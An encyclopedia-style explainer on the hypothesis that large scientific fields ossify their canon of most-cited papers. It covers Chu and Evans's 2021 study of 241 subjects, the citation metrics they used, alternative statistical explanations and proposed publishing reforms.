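# Slowed canonical progress as scientific fields grow large

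## Papers, citations and a field's canon

Slowed canonical progress is the hypothesis that when researchers in a scientific field publish very many papers a year, attention settles on papers that are already famous, and new ideas have trouble taking their place. The social scientists Johan Chu and James Evans proposed it in *Slowed canonical progress in large fields of science* (2021), along with a study of 241 academic subjects. Their evidence is citations, the entries in a paper's reference list that point to earlier papers.

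The hypothesis contradicts the common view that more papers mean faster progress. On this view, every paper adds something and might contain an important idea. Chu and Evans illustrate it with grains of sand falling onto a pile. Most grains do little, but occasionally one sets off an avalanche that reshapes the pile, so more grains should mean more avalanches. Much science policy rests on the same reasoning. Universities promote people who publish a lot, and comparisons between nations rely on totals of papers, patents and scientists. Even when people judge quality, they usually count citations, assuming that the best papers will draw the most attention.

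Chu and Evans dispute that assumption. Reading time does not grow with the literature, and it was short long before the literature reached its present size. The sociologist Robert Merton reported in *The Matthew Effect in Science* (1968) that any one chemist read about half of one percent of the articles in chemistry journals. In psychology, about half of the research reports in the core journals were each read by 1 percent of psychologists or fewer in the first couple of months. People with far too much to read place a new paper by asking which famous paper it extends, and authors, knowing this, tie their work to famous papers. Chu and Evans add that when many new ideas arrive at once, they draw attention away from one another before any of them can spread.

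### Field size and canon

A field is a body of research, such as oncology, whose members read and cite one another's work. Chu and Evans used the 241 subject categories in the Web of Science, a commercial database of papers and citations, as their fields. Field size is the number of papers that a field's researchers publish in one year. Electrical and electronic engineering, for example, has had a field size of about 100,000. Papers from earlier years don't count, so an old field with a huge literature and few new papers is considered small.

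The boundaries of a field are a matter of judgement. Most people in a subject with 100,000 papers a year work in a much narrower specialty, whose leading papers may change while the subject's do not. Chu and Evans accept that progress might now happen within specialties. They defend using the wider categories by arguing that journals, university departments and student reading lists follow them fairly closely.

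The canon is the small set of papers that a field's researchers cite most and expect one another to know. In molecular biology, it includes Marion Bradford's 1976 paper on measuring tiny amounts of protein with a dye. According to Chu and Evans, that paper had been the most-cited in its field every year since 1982. The canon has no natural boundary, so researchers choose a cut-off, such as the fifty most-cited papers or the top 0.1 percent.

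Chu and Evans count the citations that a paper receives in a single year from new papers in the same subject. Lifetime totals would be a poor guide to change because they never fall, so an old paper can keep its lead long after people have stopped citing it.

### Concentration and turnover

Citation concentration is the share of a field's new citations that goes to its most-cited papers. If one paper out of a thousand receives a tenth of the citations, concentration is high. Canon turnover is how much the list of most-cited papers changes from one year to the next. If ten of the top fifty papers drop off the list within a year, a fifth of the canon has turned over. Ossification is a fall in canon turnover, so that the same papers stay at the top year after year.

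The Gini coefficient, which economists use to measure income inequality, can also measure the concentration of citations, and Spearman's rank correlation can measure turnover. The table illustrates both with an invented field of five papers. It gives each paper's citations in year 1, in year 2, and in two alternative versions of year 2.

| | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 2 if the order reversed | Year 2 if the counts levelled out |
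|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paper V | 50 | 60 | 5 | 22 |
| Paper W | 20 | 12 | 10 | 21 |
| Paper X | 15 | 16 | 15 | 20 |
| Paper Y | 10 | 4 | 20 | 19 |
| Paper Z | 5 | 8 | 50 | 18 |
| Gini coefficient | 0.40 | 0.48 | 0.40 | 0.04 |
| Rank correlation with year 1 | | 0.8 | −1 | 1 |

The Gini coefficient is the sum of the gaps between the citation counts of every pair of papers, divided by the number of papers times the total number of citations. In year 1 the ten gaps add up to 200, so the coefficient is 200 / (5 × 100) = 0.40. In year 2 paper V has a larger lead, the gaps add up to 240, and the coefficient rises to 0.48. A coefficient of 0 means that all papers have the same number of citations. If V received all 100 citations, the coefficient would be 0.8, the maximum for five papers. This maximum approaches 1 as the number of papers grows.

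The Gini coefficient rises when a field gains papers that nobody cites. If five more papers appear in year 1 and receive no citations, V still has half of all citations, yet the coefficient jumps from 0.40 to 0.70. A growing field can therefore look more unequal because it has gained a long tail of neglected papers, so it helps to know the top papers' share of citations as well. Citation inflation, the growth in the total number of citations each year as papers multiply and reference lists lengthen, does not by itself change the coefficient, which stays the same if every paper's count doubles.

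Spearman's rank correlation compares papers' positions and ignores their citation counts. Between year 1 and year 2, W and X swap second and third place, and Y and Z swap fourth and fifth. The formula is 1 − 6S / (n(n² − 1)), where n is the number of papers and S is the sum of the squared changes in position. Four of the five papers have each moved one place, so S = 4, and the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. A value of 1 means that the order has not changed, −1 that it has reversed, and a value near 0 that last year's ranking does not help predict this year's. Chu and Evans calculate the correlation between consecutive years for the fifty most-cited papers in a subject, where a high correlation means low turnover.

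### Cumulative advantage

The usual explanation for unequal citations is cumulative advantage, the tendency of papers that already have citations to attract more. A researcher who keeps seeing a paper in reference lists reads it and cites it, which adds it to another reference list.

The idea goes back to Merton, who observed that well-known scientists get more credit than unknown ones for comparable work. He named this the Matthew effect, after a verse in the Gospel of Matthew. In 1976 the historian of science Derek de Solla Price turned it into a probability model that also applies to papers, in *A General Theory of Bibliometric and Other Cumulative Advantage Processes*. In network models, the same process is called preferential attachment.

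In Price's simplest version, identical papers end up unequal through luck alone. Each paper has an urn that starts with one red ball and one black ball, and balls are drawn one at a time. A red ball counts as a success and goes back into the urn with another red ball, which makes the next success more likely. A black ball ends the drawing for that paper. Out of 1,000 papers, about 500 finish with no successes, about 100 have nine or more, and about ten have 99 or more.

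Cumulative advantage is also how a good new paper ordinarily becomes well known. A few citations lead to a few more until the whole field has heard of it. Chu and Evans hypothesize that in a very large field, new papers can no longer gain attention through this gradual process, while the papers that are already the most cited continue to benefit from it.

### The disruption index

Researchers use the disruption index, usually written D or CD, to measure whether a new paper has pushed older ones aside, which citation counts don't show. Funk and Owen-Smith devised it for American patents in *A Dynamic Network Measure of Technological Change* (2017). They reasoned that later inventors will cite both an invention and the technology it built on if the invention improves that technology, but will cite only the invention if it makes that technology obsolete.

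The calculation starts from one paper, the focal paper, and sorts later papers into three groups. Let i be the number that cite the focal paper and none of its references, j the number that cite the focal paper and at least one of its references, and k the number that cite at least one of its references but not the focal paper. Then

D = (i − j) / (i + j + k)

The result lies between −1 and 1. Funk and Owen-Smith give the example of a patent followed by six later patents. Three cite only the original patent, two cite both it and its predecessors, and one cites only the predecessors. So D = (3 − 2) / (3 + 2 + 1) = 1/6, or about 0.17, which is mildly disruptive.

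Suppose the predecessors in this example were famous, and k, the number of later patents citing only them, were 95 instead of 1. D would drop to 1/100, although the people who used the focal patent had behaved exactly as before. A large k pulls D towards zero from either side but cannot change its sign, which depends only on whether i is larger than j. Anyone comparing fields of different sizes therefore has to separate the share of papers with D above zero from the average size of D, since the two can move for different reasons.

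In practice k is nearly always large. Lin, Li and Wu (2025), in *The Disruption Index Measures Displacement*, examined 22 million papers with ten or more citations and found that a typical paper's most-cited reference had 119 times as many citations as the paper itself. They conclude that D mainly reflects whether a paper has displaced its most-cited reference. Few papers do this, and the median score across 42 million papers was about −0.0001. The average for papers that won their authors a Nobel prize was only 0.1. James Watson and Francis Crick's 1953 paper on the structure of DNA, which replaced a rival model by Linus Pauling and Robert Corey, scores 0.96, while a Human Genome Project paper with a similarly high citation count scores −0.017. In the data that Chu and Evans used, 0.0256 was enough to put a paper in the top 5 percent, so a score that looks tiny may still be unusually high.

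Disruption in this sense differs from novelty. Leibel and Bornmann (2023) explain in *What do we know about the disruption index in scientometrics?* that measures of novelty are based on unusual combinations in a paper's own reference list, so a paper can be novel on the day it appears. Its disruption score depends on what later papers cite. On this index, more disruption means less consolidation, although a paper might well replace some earlier work and strengthen the rest.

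American patent law requires inventors to cite relevant earlier technology, and examiners check the list, but scientists' references face no comparable legal test. The case for applying the patent index to papers therefore depends on how closely scientists' citations reflect the work they build on.

### Three separate claims

Discussions of large fields often treat three claims as one: that citations are unequal, that the canon has stopped changing, and that knowledge advances more slowly. The claims are easy to confuse because one explanation can connect them, but each could be true without the others.

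In the example of five invented papers, inequality and ossification change independently. When the order of the papers reverses, the Gini coefficient is 0.40 in both years, but the least-cited paper has become the most-cited. When the counts level out, inequality nearly disappears, but the ranking stays the same. A rise in citation concentration is therefore no evidence that the same papers are on top each year, which can only be checked by tracking individual papers.

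A fixed canon does not necessarily mean slower progress, as Bradford's protein method shows. Biologists cite it because they needed to measure protein while studying something else, and what they found may be entirely new. Chu and Evans grant that it is hard to call molecular biology stagnant in the decades when Bradford's paper topped its citation list. In response, they point to economists who found that similar scientific gains now take far more effort and money than they used to. This is important evidence about progress, but research may have become more expensive for reasons unrelated to which papers people cite. A field could also replace its canon and learn little, if the new papers are cited because they are fashionable.

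The Gini coefficient gives evidence about inequality, and the rank correlation about ossification. The disruption index records whether later authors cite a paper without citing its references. That is closer to turnover, though writers tend to present the index as a measure of progress. Larrègue and Gingras (2026) argue in *The disruption index does not measure scientific innovation* that a shift in these citation patterns is only bibliographic unless someone shows that ideas shifted too. Evidence that knowledge is advancing more slowly has to come at least partly from outside the reference lists, for instance from how long known problems stay unsolved or how much a field's methods improve on the same task.

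Each of the following cases is evidence for only one of these claims. A list of famous papers that stays the same for twenty years is evidence of ossification, but it does not show whether the people citing those papers have been learning more slowly.

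## The 2021 study of 241 subjects

The theory behind the 2021 study began as a theory about business. Johan Chu argued that a crowd of new competitors can protect a market leader, because it harms the nearest challengers more than the leader. Economists usually expect such a crowd to weaken the leader. Chu tested the theory in a doctoral dissertation, *Durable Dominance* (2014), using thirty years of data on American mutual funds. When a similar new fund opened, 96.5 percent of existing funds then attracted less money from investors, but the top 1.3 percent gained almost $70 million on average.

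The dissertation also covers company directors. In 2000, a director with seats on many boards was about twice as likely to gain another seat as a director with only one. By 2010 this cumulative advantage had disappeared, which closed the usual route to the top, and very few new people had risen to hold many seats. *A Theory of Durable Dominance* (Chu, 2018) added simulations in which a leader stayed on top much longer once a rush of new competitors had made the smaller ones fluctuate less. Small fluctuations rarely add up to the long run of growth a challenger needs to catch the leader.

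Unlike an investor, who can put a given dollar into only one fund, an author can cite both a famous paper and a new one. But papers do compete for reading time, and Chu and Evans start their argument about science from that competition.

### Overload and crowding

The argument has two parts, which can be called overload and crowding. Overload affects the people who judge new work. Reviewers who classify each paper by its resemblance to a famous one have trouble with a paper that resembles none, so it is less likely to be published and, if published, less likely to be read and cited. Researchers respond by citing a famous paper as what the sociologist Arthur Stinchcombe called an intellectual badge, and by avoiding projects that nobody could classify. Each new paper therefore adds to the citations of the papers that already have the most.

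Crowding would occur even if every reviewer were patient and fair. A new idea normally takes time to spread from a few readers to their colleagues and then to the rest of the field. If other new ideas keep arriving in the meantime, each one reaches only a small group of researchers before the next draws attention away, much as avalanches on a sandpile break one another up when the sand falls too fast. Many new ideas then have some local success, but none becomes known throughout the field.

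Evans later described this as a field's carrying capacity in an interview with the physicist Sean Carroll. He sees a field as a conversation, which can hold only so many ideas. Evans expects that if two fields merged, the new field would keep a narrower range of ideas than the two had separately, because ideas that once had their own audiences would compete for the same one. The 2021 study did not examine mergers.

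Overload and crowding call for different remedies. Giving reviewers more time would help with overload but do little about crowding. It is hard to tell from reference lists which of the two is occurring, because both would give famous papers a larger share of citations and leave new papers with less chance of becoming famous.

Chu and Evans derive six predictions. When a field publishes many papers in a year, compared with when it publishes few:

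1. New citations are more likely to go to the papers that are already the most cited.
2. The list of most-cited papers changes less from one year to the next.
3. A new paper has a smaller chance of ever entering the canon.
4. New papers that do enter the canon don't get there by gradually accumulating citations.
5. A larger proportion of new papers develop existing ideas, and a smaller proportion disrupt them.
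6. A new paper is less likely to be highly disruptive.

Some of these predictions test the theory better than others. Ordinary cumulative advantage also produces very unequal citations, so the first prediction could come true without any overload or crowding. The fourth is a stronger test because, if cumulative advantage were still working as usual, successful papers in large fields would climb slowly, as they do elsewhere.

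### The data

The study covers 90,637,277 papers published from 1960 to 2014 and 1,821,810,360 citations. Its unit of analysis is the subject-year, one of the 241 Web of Science subjects in one calendar year, so oncology in 1975 and oncology in 1976 are separate cases. Chu and Evans plot each subject-year by the logarithm of its field size, so an increase from 1,000 to 10,000 papers spans the same distance as an increase from 10,000 to 100,000.

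Axios' *New ideas are struggling to emerge from the sea of science* (2021) and the Physics Today editorial *It's all too much* (2021) both give the number of fields as ten, rather than 241. Ten is the number of large subjects for which Chu and Evans drew separate trend lines. These subjects include biochemistry, applied physics, mathematics, surgery and artificial intelligence.

Chu and Evans compare large fields with small ones in two ways, and find similar patterns in both. They compare different subjects in the same year, and they use trend lines to follow individual subjects as they grow. Neither comparison isolates the effect of size, because oncology differs from a small humanities subject in many other ways, and much else changes over the decades in which a subject grows.

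Chu and Evans have posted the subject-year figures for inequality, turnover and the rise of new papers, so other researchers can recalculate those results. The underlying citation records belong to Clarivate, which runs the Web of Science.

### Concentration: electrical engineering at three sizes

In the largest subjects, the Gini coefficient for citations is around 0.5, which is about as unequal as incomes in the most unequal countries. The table shows the fullest example, electrical and electronic engineering, which is the largest field in the data. It gives the percentage of the field's citations that went to each group of papers when the field published about 10,000, 50,000 and 100,000 papers a year. Chu and Evans report the shares of the top 0.1 percent, the top 1 percent and the bottom half, and the two middle rows follow by subtraction.

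| Share of citations (%) | 10,000 papers a year | 50,000 papers a year | 100,000 papers a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| Top 0.1 percent of papers | 1.5 | 3.5 | 5.7 |
| Next 0.9 percent | 7.1 | 8.4 | 11.0 |
| From there down to the median | 47.7 | about 68 | about 63 |
| Bottom 50 percent | 43.7 | just over 20 | just over 20 |

The most-cited 0.1 percent of papers got 1.5 percent of citations when a field published 10,000 papers a year and 5.7 percent when it published 100,000. These are 15 and 57 times what they would get if all papers were cited equally. Their share nearly quadrupled, while the share of the next 0.9 percent grew by about half.

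Between 10,000 and 50,000 papers a year, the bottom half's share fell by more than 23 percentage points, but only 3.3 of those went to the top 1 percent. The rest went to papers in the upper half but outside the top 1 percent. The pattern that Chu and Evans describe, in which attention moves towards the canon, fits the next stage better. From 50,000 to 100,000 papers, the top 1 percent gained another 4.8 points, nearly all of it from the middle.

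The count presumably leaves out papers that nobody cited that year, because the bottom half of a field's papers could hardly collect 43.7 percent of the year's citations if it included them. Every paper in the count then has at least one citation, so the bottom half's share can fall just because the average number of citations per paper rises. If the papers in the bottom half had exactly one citation each, their share would be 44 percent when the average was 1.14 and 20 percent when it was 2.5. The growing share of the top 0.1 percent is therefore better evidence of concentration.

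### Turnover and decay

For the fifty most-cited papers in a subject, the fitted rank correlation between one year and the next is 0.25 in a field of 1,000 papers and 0.74 in a field of 100,000, so much more of the order carries over in the larger field. Individual subject-years vary widely around these values, especially in small subjects, where the fiftieth paper may have so few citations that luck alone can reorder the list.

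A ranking can stay the same because the top papers keep their citations or because all papers lose them at the same rate. Chu and Evans therefore also measured how quickly citations decay. They grouped subject-years by size and papers by rank. Within each group, they estimated how many citations a paper received in the following year for each citation in the current year. A value of 1 means no loss.

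In small fields, famous papers lost citations almost as quickly as less famous ones. In fields publishing about 100,000 papers a year, the top 1 percent lost none on average, papers just below them lost about 17 percent a year, and papers around the fifth percentile and lower lost nearly a quarter. At these rates, if one paper from each group started with 100 citations a year, after five years the first would still receive 100 a year, the second 39 and the third 24.

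This is the most informative result about the canon because it shows how the list stays the same. Papers just outside the top 1 percent receive fewer citations each year, while the counts for the papers above them hold steady. But those steady counts are partly due to the field's growth. As a field grows, more papers make citations each year, so a paper can receive as many as it did last year and still have a smaller share of the total.

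### How new papers reach the top

The third prediction concerns the chance that a new paper will ever be among the 0.1 percent most cited in its subject, even for a single year. Papers published alongside many others had a lower chance, both across subjects of different sizes in 1980 and within the ten largest subjects as they grew. Each paper's chance could have stayed the same, because the top 0.1 percent includes more papers as a field grows. The lower chance doesn't mean that fewer new papers reach the top 0.1 percent in total, because many more papers are published.

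Papers that reached the top 0.1 percent did so faster in larger fields. A line fitted to the subjects of 1980 gives a median time of nine years for papers published alongside 1,000 others, and less than one year for those published alongside 100,000. Both figures exclude papers that never reached the top 0.1 percent, and the second depends on the linear trend holding for the very largest fields.

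Nine years is about what one would expect if people find a paper in a reference list, read it and cite it in their own work. That can't happen in under a year, because researchers have to write and publish their own papers before others can find the citation, so they must have learned of the papers that rose that quickly in some other way. Chu's interpretation, as quoted by Axios, is that success in a large field is "predetermined socially rather than scholarly". But the study measured only how long the papers took to rise, not how researchers heard of them, and a long-awaited result would rise just as fast as a mediocre paper from a famous laboratory.

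### Disruption

For the last two predictions, Chu and Evans used disruption scores that Lingfei Wu and colleagues had already calculated. In fields publishing 1,000 papers a year, about 49 percent of new papers have a disruption score (D) above 0, meaning that more later papers cite them alone than cite them together with their references. The figure is 27 percent at 10,000 papers a year and 13 percent at 100,000. Highly disruptive papers, those scoring in the top 5 percent of the whole dataset, fall from 8.8 percent of new papers at a field size of 1,000 to 3.6 percent at 10,000 and 0.6 percent at 100,000.

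The steeper decline, in high D scores, is the weaker evidence because heavily cited references pull D towards zero, and larger fields could have fewer high scores for that reason alone. The share of papers with D above 0 doesn't have this problem, but it depends on complete reference lists. Missing references are at issue in a dispute in *Nature* over a separate study of declining disruption, according to INSEAD, the business school of one of that study's authors.

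### Field size or passing time

Most subjects have grown over the years, so any change over time in how scientists cite could look like an effect of field size. Chu and Evans, in *Supplementary Information for Slowed Canonical Progress in Large Fields of Science*, call this the most salient alternative explanation. They suggest that researchers in a young field might try many approaches until they find a fruitful one, and that the canon that forms around it might then attract more researchers. The settled canon would then be a cause of the field's growth instead of a consequence.

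The study tested this with a regression on the rank correlation of the top fifty. The regression compares each subject only with itself in other years, which removes permanent differences between subjects, and includes the calendar year, which removes any steady change common to all subjects. With these controls, a tenfold increase in field size raises the correlation by 0.09. Growth from 1,000 to 100,000 papers would therefore add 0.18, little more than a third of the 0.49 difference between the headline figures (0.25 at 1,000 papers and 0.74 at 100,000).

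The remaining effect of a tenfold increase in field size is statistically clear, and it stays at 0.09 when each year gets its own adjustment. It is about the same as the effect of 15 years passing, so size would contribute as much as time only if a subject grew tenfold every 15 years, or roughly 17 percent a year. Science as a whole has grown more slowly. He, Sun and Lu (2023) report in *Research Explosion* that the accumulated number of papers with reference lists was about 63 times as large in 2020 as in 1960, which is growth of around 7 percent a year. If a typical Web of Science subject grew at that pace, Chu and Evans's estimate implies that time did about twice as much as field size to stabilise its canon.

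When year and field size rise together, a regression may not separate their effects well. Chu and Evans answer that the two are sometimes only loosely linked. In biochemistry and molecular biology, their correlation is just 0.32, yet the citation patterns resemble those of other large subjects. Chu and Evans say they can't directly rule out that the canon came before the growth, but they doubt that any early canon could guide a field well for many decades. That is a reason to think an old canon is bad for a field, but it doesn't settle which came first.

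This regression deals only with the second prediction. The supplement also has regressions that separate field size from time for how often authors cite the most-cited papers, but only in electrical engineering. For decay and the rise of new papers, it has graphs of the ten largest subjects but no estimates that separate size from time. For disruption it has neither such graphs nor such estimates, so the fall from 49 percent to 13 percent could reflect when papers were published as much as how many were published alongside them.

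He and colleagues looked for a related effect in 60.8 million papers from another database, Microsoft Academic Graph, published from 1960 to 2015. They estimated how many citations a paper receives in its first five years, given the size of the literature when it appeared and the make-up of its reference list. In 15 of 20 broad fields, a larger literature was associated with fewer citations for new papers. The exceptions were chemistry, materials science, environmental science, biology and engineering.

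This offers Chu and Evans only modest support. The study by He and colleagues measured the literature as all the papers published in every field up to a given year. That number is the same for every paper from that year and always rises, so its effect can't be separated from the passing of time. The exceptions also weaken the support, since biochemistry and electrical engineering are among the largest subjects in the 2021 study. Large fields also neglected fewer papers than the smallest ones. Within five years of publication, 17 percent of papers in biology and 23 percent in medicine had no citations, compared with 57 percent in history and 62 percent in art, the two smallest fields.

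### The same authors in a larger field

A field's citation habits could also change as younger researchers replace older ones. If older engineers learned to read widely when their field was small, and younger ones learned to rely on a few famous papers, this turnover would make the canon more fixed. Chu and Evans tested this in electrical engineering by comparing the same authors' citations at different times.

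Individual authors changed their citation habits as their fields grew. When a field was ten times larger, the same author's citations were about 1.8 percentage points more likely to go to a paper in the top 0.1 percent, 2.1 points more likely to go to one in the top 1 percent, and 2.2 points less likely to go to one in the bottom half. In a separate analysis that did not hold the author constant, current field size mattered 16 to 30 times as much as the field's size when the author first published, so veteran authors were affected too.

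These effects are smaller than the changes in the field as a whole. As electrical engineering grew from 10,000 to 100,000 papers a year, the share of citations going to the top 0.1 percent of papers rose by 4.2 percentage points and the share going to the top 1 percent rose by 8.1. Changes in individual authors' habits would account for almost half of the first increase and about a quarter of the second. This comparison is rough because the regressions also allow for a trend over time. The regressions explain at most 2 percent of the variation in where citations go, although individual citations are hard to predict anyway.

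This is still the closest the study comes to observing the process the theory describes, because it follows the same people as their field grows. But it does not show why they cite the papers they do. An engineer might cite famous papers more often because they have no time to read anything else, or because they have moved to a topic where those papers are more useful.

### What the authors leave open

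Chu and Evans state that their analyses can't rule out other causes. They had no data on how long people spent reading, what reviewers thought of unfamiliar papers or which projects authors abandoned. They offer overload and crowding as explanations for the citation patterns, but did not test them separately from those patterns.

Evans has since given two other reasons for slower progress besides information overload. On the University of Chicago's podcast *Big Brains*, he said that researchers have already made the easier discoveries in established fields, and that careers now reward publishing a lot and staying close to what others are doing. These career pressures are a problem for the 2021 argument because, if they lead scientists both to write more papers and to build on safe, famous work, field size and ossification would rise together even if neither caused the other.

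Chu and Evans also acknowledge that using subjects as the unit of analysis is a limitation. Repeating the study for narrower specialties would require a better way to group papers, perhaps by detecting clusters in the citation network as they form and change. Physics Today's editorial raised the concern that such broad categories might create a false pattern. Applied physics, for example, covered lasers, magnetic tape and, from the late 1980s, high-temperature superconductors as each came into fashion. The editorial still accepted the study's conclusions, because it is hard to see how changing topics would make the canon steadily more rigid.

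### Proposed remedies

Chu and Evans consider publishing fewer papers an impractical solution to slowed progress, because a scientist who cut back would damage their own career and those of their students. Limits on the number of papers could even make matters worse, since people who can publish only a few may choose the safest ones. In *Too many papers?*, a set of lecture slides, Chu (2022) advises scientists with unusual ideas that they may need to leave their field, or academia, because a large field is very hard to change from inside.

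Chu and Evans instead propose four changes to the way scientists publish, earn promotion and train, none of which they tested. One is a clearer hierarchy of journals, in which the most prestigious set aside pages for work that is less tied to the canon. They believe that the spread of journals and the practice of finding articles individually online have blurred the hierarchy, making it harder for a field to notice the same new paper at the same time. A few widely read journals could reduce crowding by giving some new ideas a large audience at once. But the result would depend on the editors, who are as short of time as other readers and have the same reasons to prefer work they can relate to papers they already know.

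Chu and Evans would also like universities, especially the most prestigious, to reward fewer, deeper and more novel papers. American Scientist's *The Case for Quantity in Science Publishing* (2025) argues against this. It cites a study by Daniele Fanelli and Vincent Larivière that found no meaningful increase in individual researchers' publication rates over a century. If that is right, fields have grown mainly because there are more scientists, and asking each of them to write less would not address the cause. The article also cites evidence that a scientist's most influential paper is equally likely to come at any point in their sequence of publications, so every paper is another chance at an important one. This supports quantity only if other scientists notice the important paper when it appears, which Chu and Evans doubt. A trial could compare work from departments that adopted the proposed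 rewards with work from departments that did not, but neither side reports one.

The third proposal is to change graduate training so that young researchers become more comfortable with ideas that draw little on the canon. Chu and Evans say little about how this would work.

Their remaining proposal, a standard measure of how far a paper departs from the canon, has come closest to being tested. Funders, journals and promotion committees could use such a measure to recognise unusual work before anyone cites it. In September 2025, the University of Sussex and several partners launched a competition to build tools that detect novelty in new papers. *Science Policy Research Unit joint metascience project explores how AI can spot novel scientific research* (Anajama, 2026) reports that more than 41,000 experts rated the novelty of 37,480 recent papers, and 30 teams tried to predict their ratings.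 The winner was LENS, an AI system from the Jülich Research Centre in Germany that reads a paper's full text and references.

The contest showed that software can approximate experts' opinions of novelty. It did not measure distance from a canon, and a paper can be new in ways unrelated to which famous works it cites. It also did not test whether unusual papers do better once committees have the scores. RAND Europe's *Metascience Novelty Indicators Challenge* describes follow-up work on how funders and evaluators might use the tools, including the risk of perverse incentives. If promotion depended on a novelty score, authors could learn to write for it, just as Chu and Evans believe they now write for reviewers who look for a famous paper.

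## Other explanations for a stable list of most-cited papers

Chu and Evans interpret their results as a sign that researchers in large fields pay attention differently. But a larger field also produces more citations, and that alone can stabilise a ranking or make it look more unequal. Two original calculations, which use invented numbers and are not published results, give an idea of how large these effects can be.

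### Chance in the yearly counts

Suppose each paper has a fixed appeal, defined as its average number of citations per year. The actual number varies around that average by chance. If citations arrive independently, the yearly counts follow a Poisson distribution, in which the variance equals the mean.

Let M be the average appeal of the papers in a field, and V the variance of appeal between papers. A paper's counts in two different years have only its appeal in common, so the covariance between the years is V. Within one year, the variance of the counts is V from differences in appeal plus M from luck. The correlation between one year and the next is therefore

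V / (V + M)

If M is 10 and V is 16, the correlation is 16/26, or 0.62. If the field then makes ten times as many citations, so that every paper's appeal is ten times larger, M rises to 100 and V rises to 1,600, because multiplying every value by ten multiplies the variance by 100. The correlation becomes 1,600/1,700, or 0.94. It rises because luck reorders papers less when the counts are large, even though the papers' relative appeal and the way researchers choose references haven't changed.

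This is directly relevant to the 2021 finding that the rank correlation of the top fifty papers was 0.25 in small fields and 0.74 in large ones. The numbers aren't strictly comparable, because the formula covers all papers and uses counts instead of ranks. But the correlation rises in both cases, and the increase of 0.32 in the invented example is well above the 0.09 that Chu and Evans estimated for a tenfold increase in field size after controlling for time. Another tenfold increase in citations would raise the correlation only from 0.94 to 0.99, so luck could not explain a ranking that kept getting much more stable once its papers had very large counts.

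Luck could also explain part of the difference between small and large fields in how fast famous papers lose citations. A paper near the top of this year's ranking has usually had good luck as well as high appeal, and the luck does not carry over to next year. In the smaller invented field, the best straight-line prediction for a paper with 30 citations this year is about 22 next year, a loss of roughly a quarter. In the larger field, the prediction for a paper with 300 citations is 288, a loss of 4 percent. Chu and Evans found a similar contrast. In small fields, famous papers lost citations almost as quickly as others, while in the largest fields the top 1 percent lost none on average.

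The same doubt applies to a new paper's chance of reaching the canon. Chu and Evans counted any paper that was in the top 0.1 percent for even one year, so more papers qualify when luck reorders the ranking every year.

Someone could measure how much luck contributes by deleting citations at random from a large field until it had as many as a small one, then recalculating the rank correlation. The data Chu and Evans posted online include one correlation for each subject and year but no citation counts for individual papers, so this check would need the Web of Science records. As early as 1980, *Inequality and Scientific Productivity* proposed a measure of inequality that allows for random variation in publications and citations.

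### Whole numbers and uncited papers

The other calculation concerns counts that leave out uncited papers, so every paper has at least one citation. If the bottom half of papers in electrical engineering had exactly one citation each, their share of citations would fall from 43.7 to 20 percent just because the average per paper rose from 1.14 to 2.5.

The one-citation minimum also limits the Gini coefficient. Every paper has at least one citation, so only the citations beyond the first can be unequally distributed. The coefficient therefore cannot exceed (m − 1)/m, where m is the average number of citations per paper. This maximum is 0.12 when the average is 1.14 and 0.60 when it is 2.5. Whatever its researchers read, a field with the lower average could not reach the coefficients of around 0.5 that Chu and Evans found in the largest subjects.

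Even the growing share of the top 0.1 percent, which is better evidence of concentration, is not conclusive. Among 1,000 cited papers, the top 0.1 percent is one paper. If the average is 1.14 citations, that paper's 1.5 percent share is 17 citations. If the average is 2.5, its 5.7 percent share is about 142. But every cited paper has at least one citation by definition. Excluding one citation per paper, the top paper received between 11 and 12 percent of the remaining citations in the first case and about 9 percent in the second. On these assumptions, the apparent increase in concentration at the top disappears. The averages are guesses based on the bottom half's share, so settling the matter would require the underlying data.

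The regressions that follow individual electrical engineers have the same problem, because they also measure how often a citation goes to the top group. If that group's share rises for arithmetical reasons, an engineer will appear to favour it more even without changing how they choose references.

Neither calculation explains why successful new papers reach the top sooner in large fields, or why fewer papers there have disruption scores above zero.

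### Models in which habits stay the same

Kim, Adolph and colleagues (2020), in *The Influence of Changing Marginals on Measures of Inequality in Scholarly Citations*, simulated how growth affects measures of inequality. They sorted imaginary papers into four tiers, from the top 1 percent to the bottom 70 percent, and made a paper in each tier four times as likely to receive a citation as one in the tier below, so a top paper was always 64 times as likely to receive one as a bottom paper. They ran the simulation with the actual numbers of papers and citations for four broad fields from 1996 to 2014.

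The Gini coefficient fell as total citations grew, although the inequality built into the model stayed the same. With more citations, more papers received at least one. This bias is opposite to the whole-number effect because Kim and colleagues included uncited papers. Growth can therefore lower the coefficient when a study includes uncited papers and raise it when a study excludes them.

To correct for growth, Kim and colleagues drew random samples from each later year, with the same numbers of papers and citations as in 1996. Most of the decline in inequality then disappeared. They also compared health, the social sciences, and mathematics and computer science after reducing each to 30,000 papers and 30,000 citations a year. Most of the differences between the fields disappeared too, although mathematics and computer science remained slightly more concentrated. The same problem could affect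 Chu and Evans's comparisons of large subjects with small ones. But Kim and colleagues did not apply their correction to the stability of rankings. Their main analysis also counted only the citations that papers received in their first two years, though checks using four or six years found largely similar trends.

In *The Gerontocratization of Science*, Houssard, Gargiulo and colleagues (2024) found that citations in 16 disciplines became more unequal between 1980 and 2019, and that the fifty most-cited papers changed less from year to year. To see whether growth could be responsible, they simulated a literature in which each new paper has ten references. Each reference has an 80 percent chance of going to a paper that already has citations, with more-cited papers more likely to be chosen. Otherwise it goes to a recent paper that nobody has cited. Papers with no citations after two years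 drop out.

Under these fixed rules, faster growth in the literature made citations more unequal and the list of the fifty most-cited papers more stable. When many papers arrive at once, each gets too few early citations to compete with established ones. This resembles the crowding that Chu and Evans describe, and it can happen without any change in how people read.

The model makes stability easier than it is in reality, because its papers never become outdated. The model is also about the rate of growth, whereas the 2021 hypothesis is about size. A field that publishes 100,000 papers every year is very large, but its annual output is not growing. Houssard and colleagues found some support for the model in their data, because inequality rose more in faster-growing disciplines, but they did not estimate how much of the real change growth had caused. They also found that the share of references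 going to previously uncited papers had fallen slightly over time, so real citing patterns were less constant than the model's.

### Why long-run counts disagree

Evans (2008), who also co-wrote the 2021 study, suggested a different reason for a narrowing canon, the move to online journals. *Electronic Publication and the Narrowing of Science and Scholarship* compared each journal and subfield with itself as more of its back issues went online. Each additional year of free online issues was associated with 14 percent fewer distinct articles cited. Evans argued that people browsing printed journals come across work they weren't looking for, while people searching online follow links to papers that others already cite.

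Citations also became more concentrated in most of his comparisons. He measured concentration with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index, the sum of the squares of each article's share of citations. Ten more years of commercial online access raised the index within a typical journal from 0.088 to 0.105, while free access slightly lowered it.

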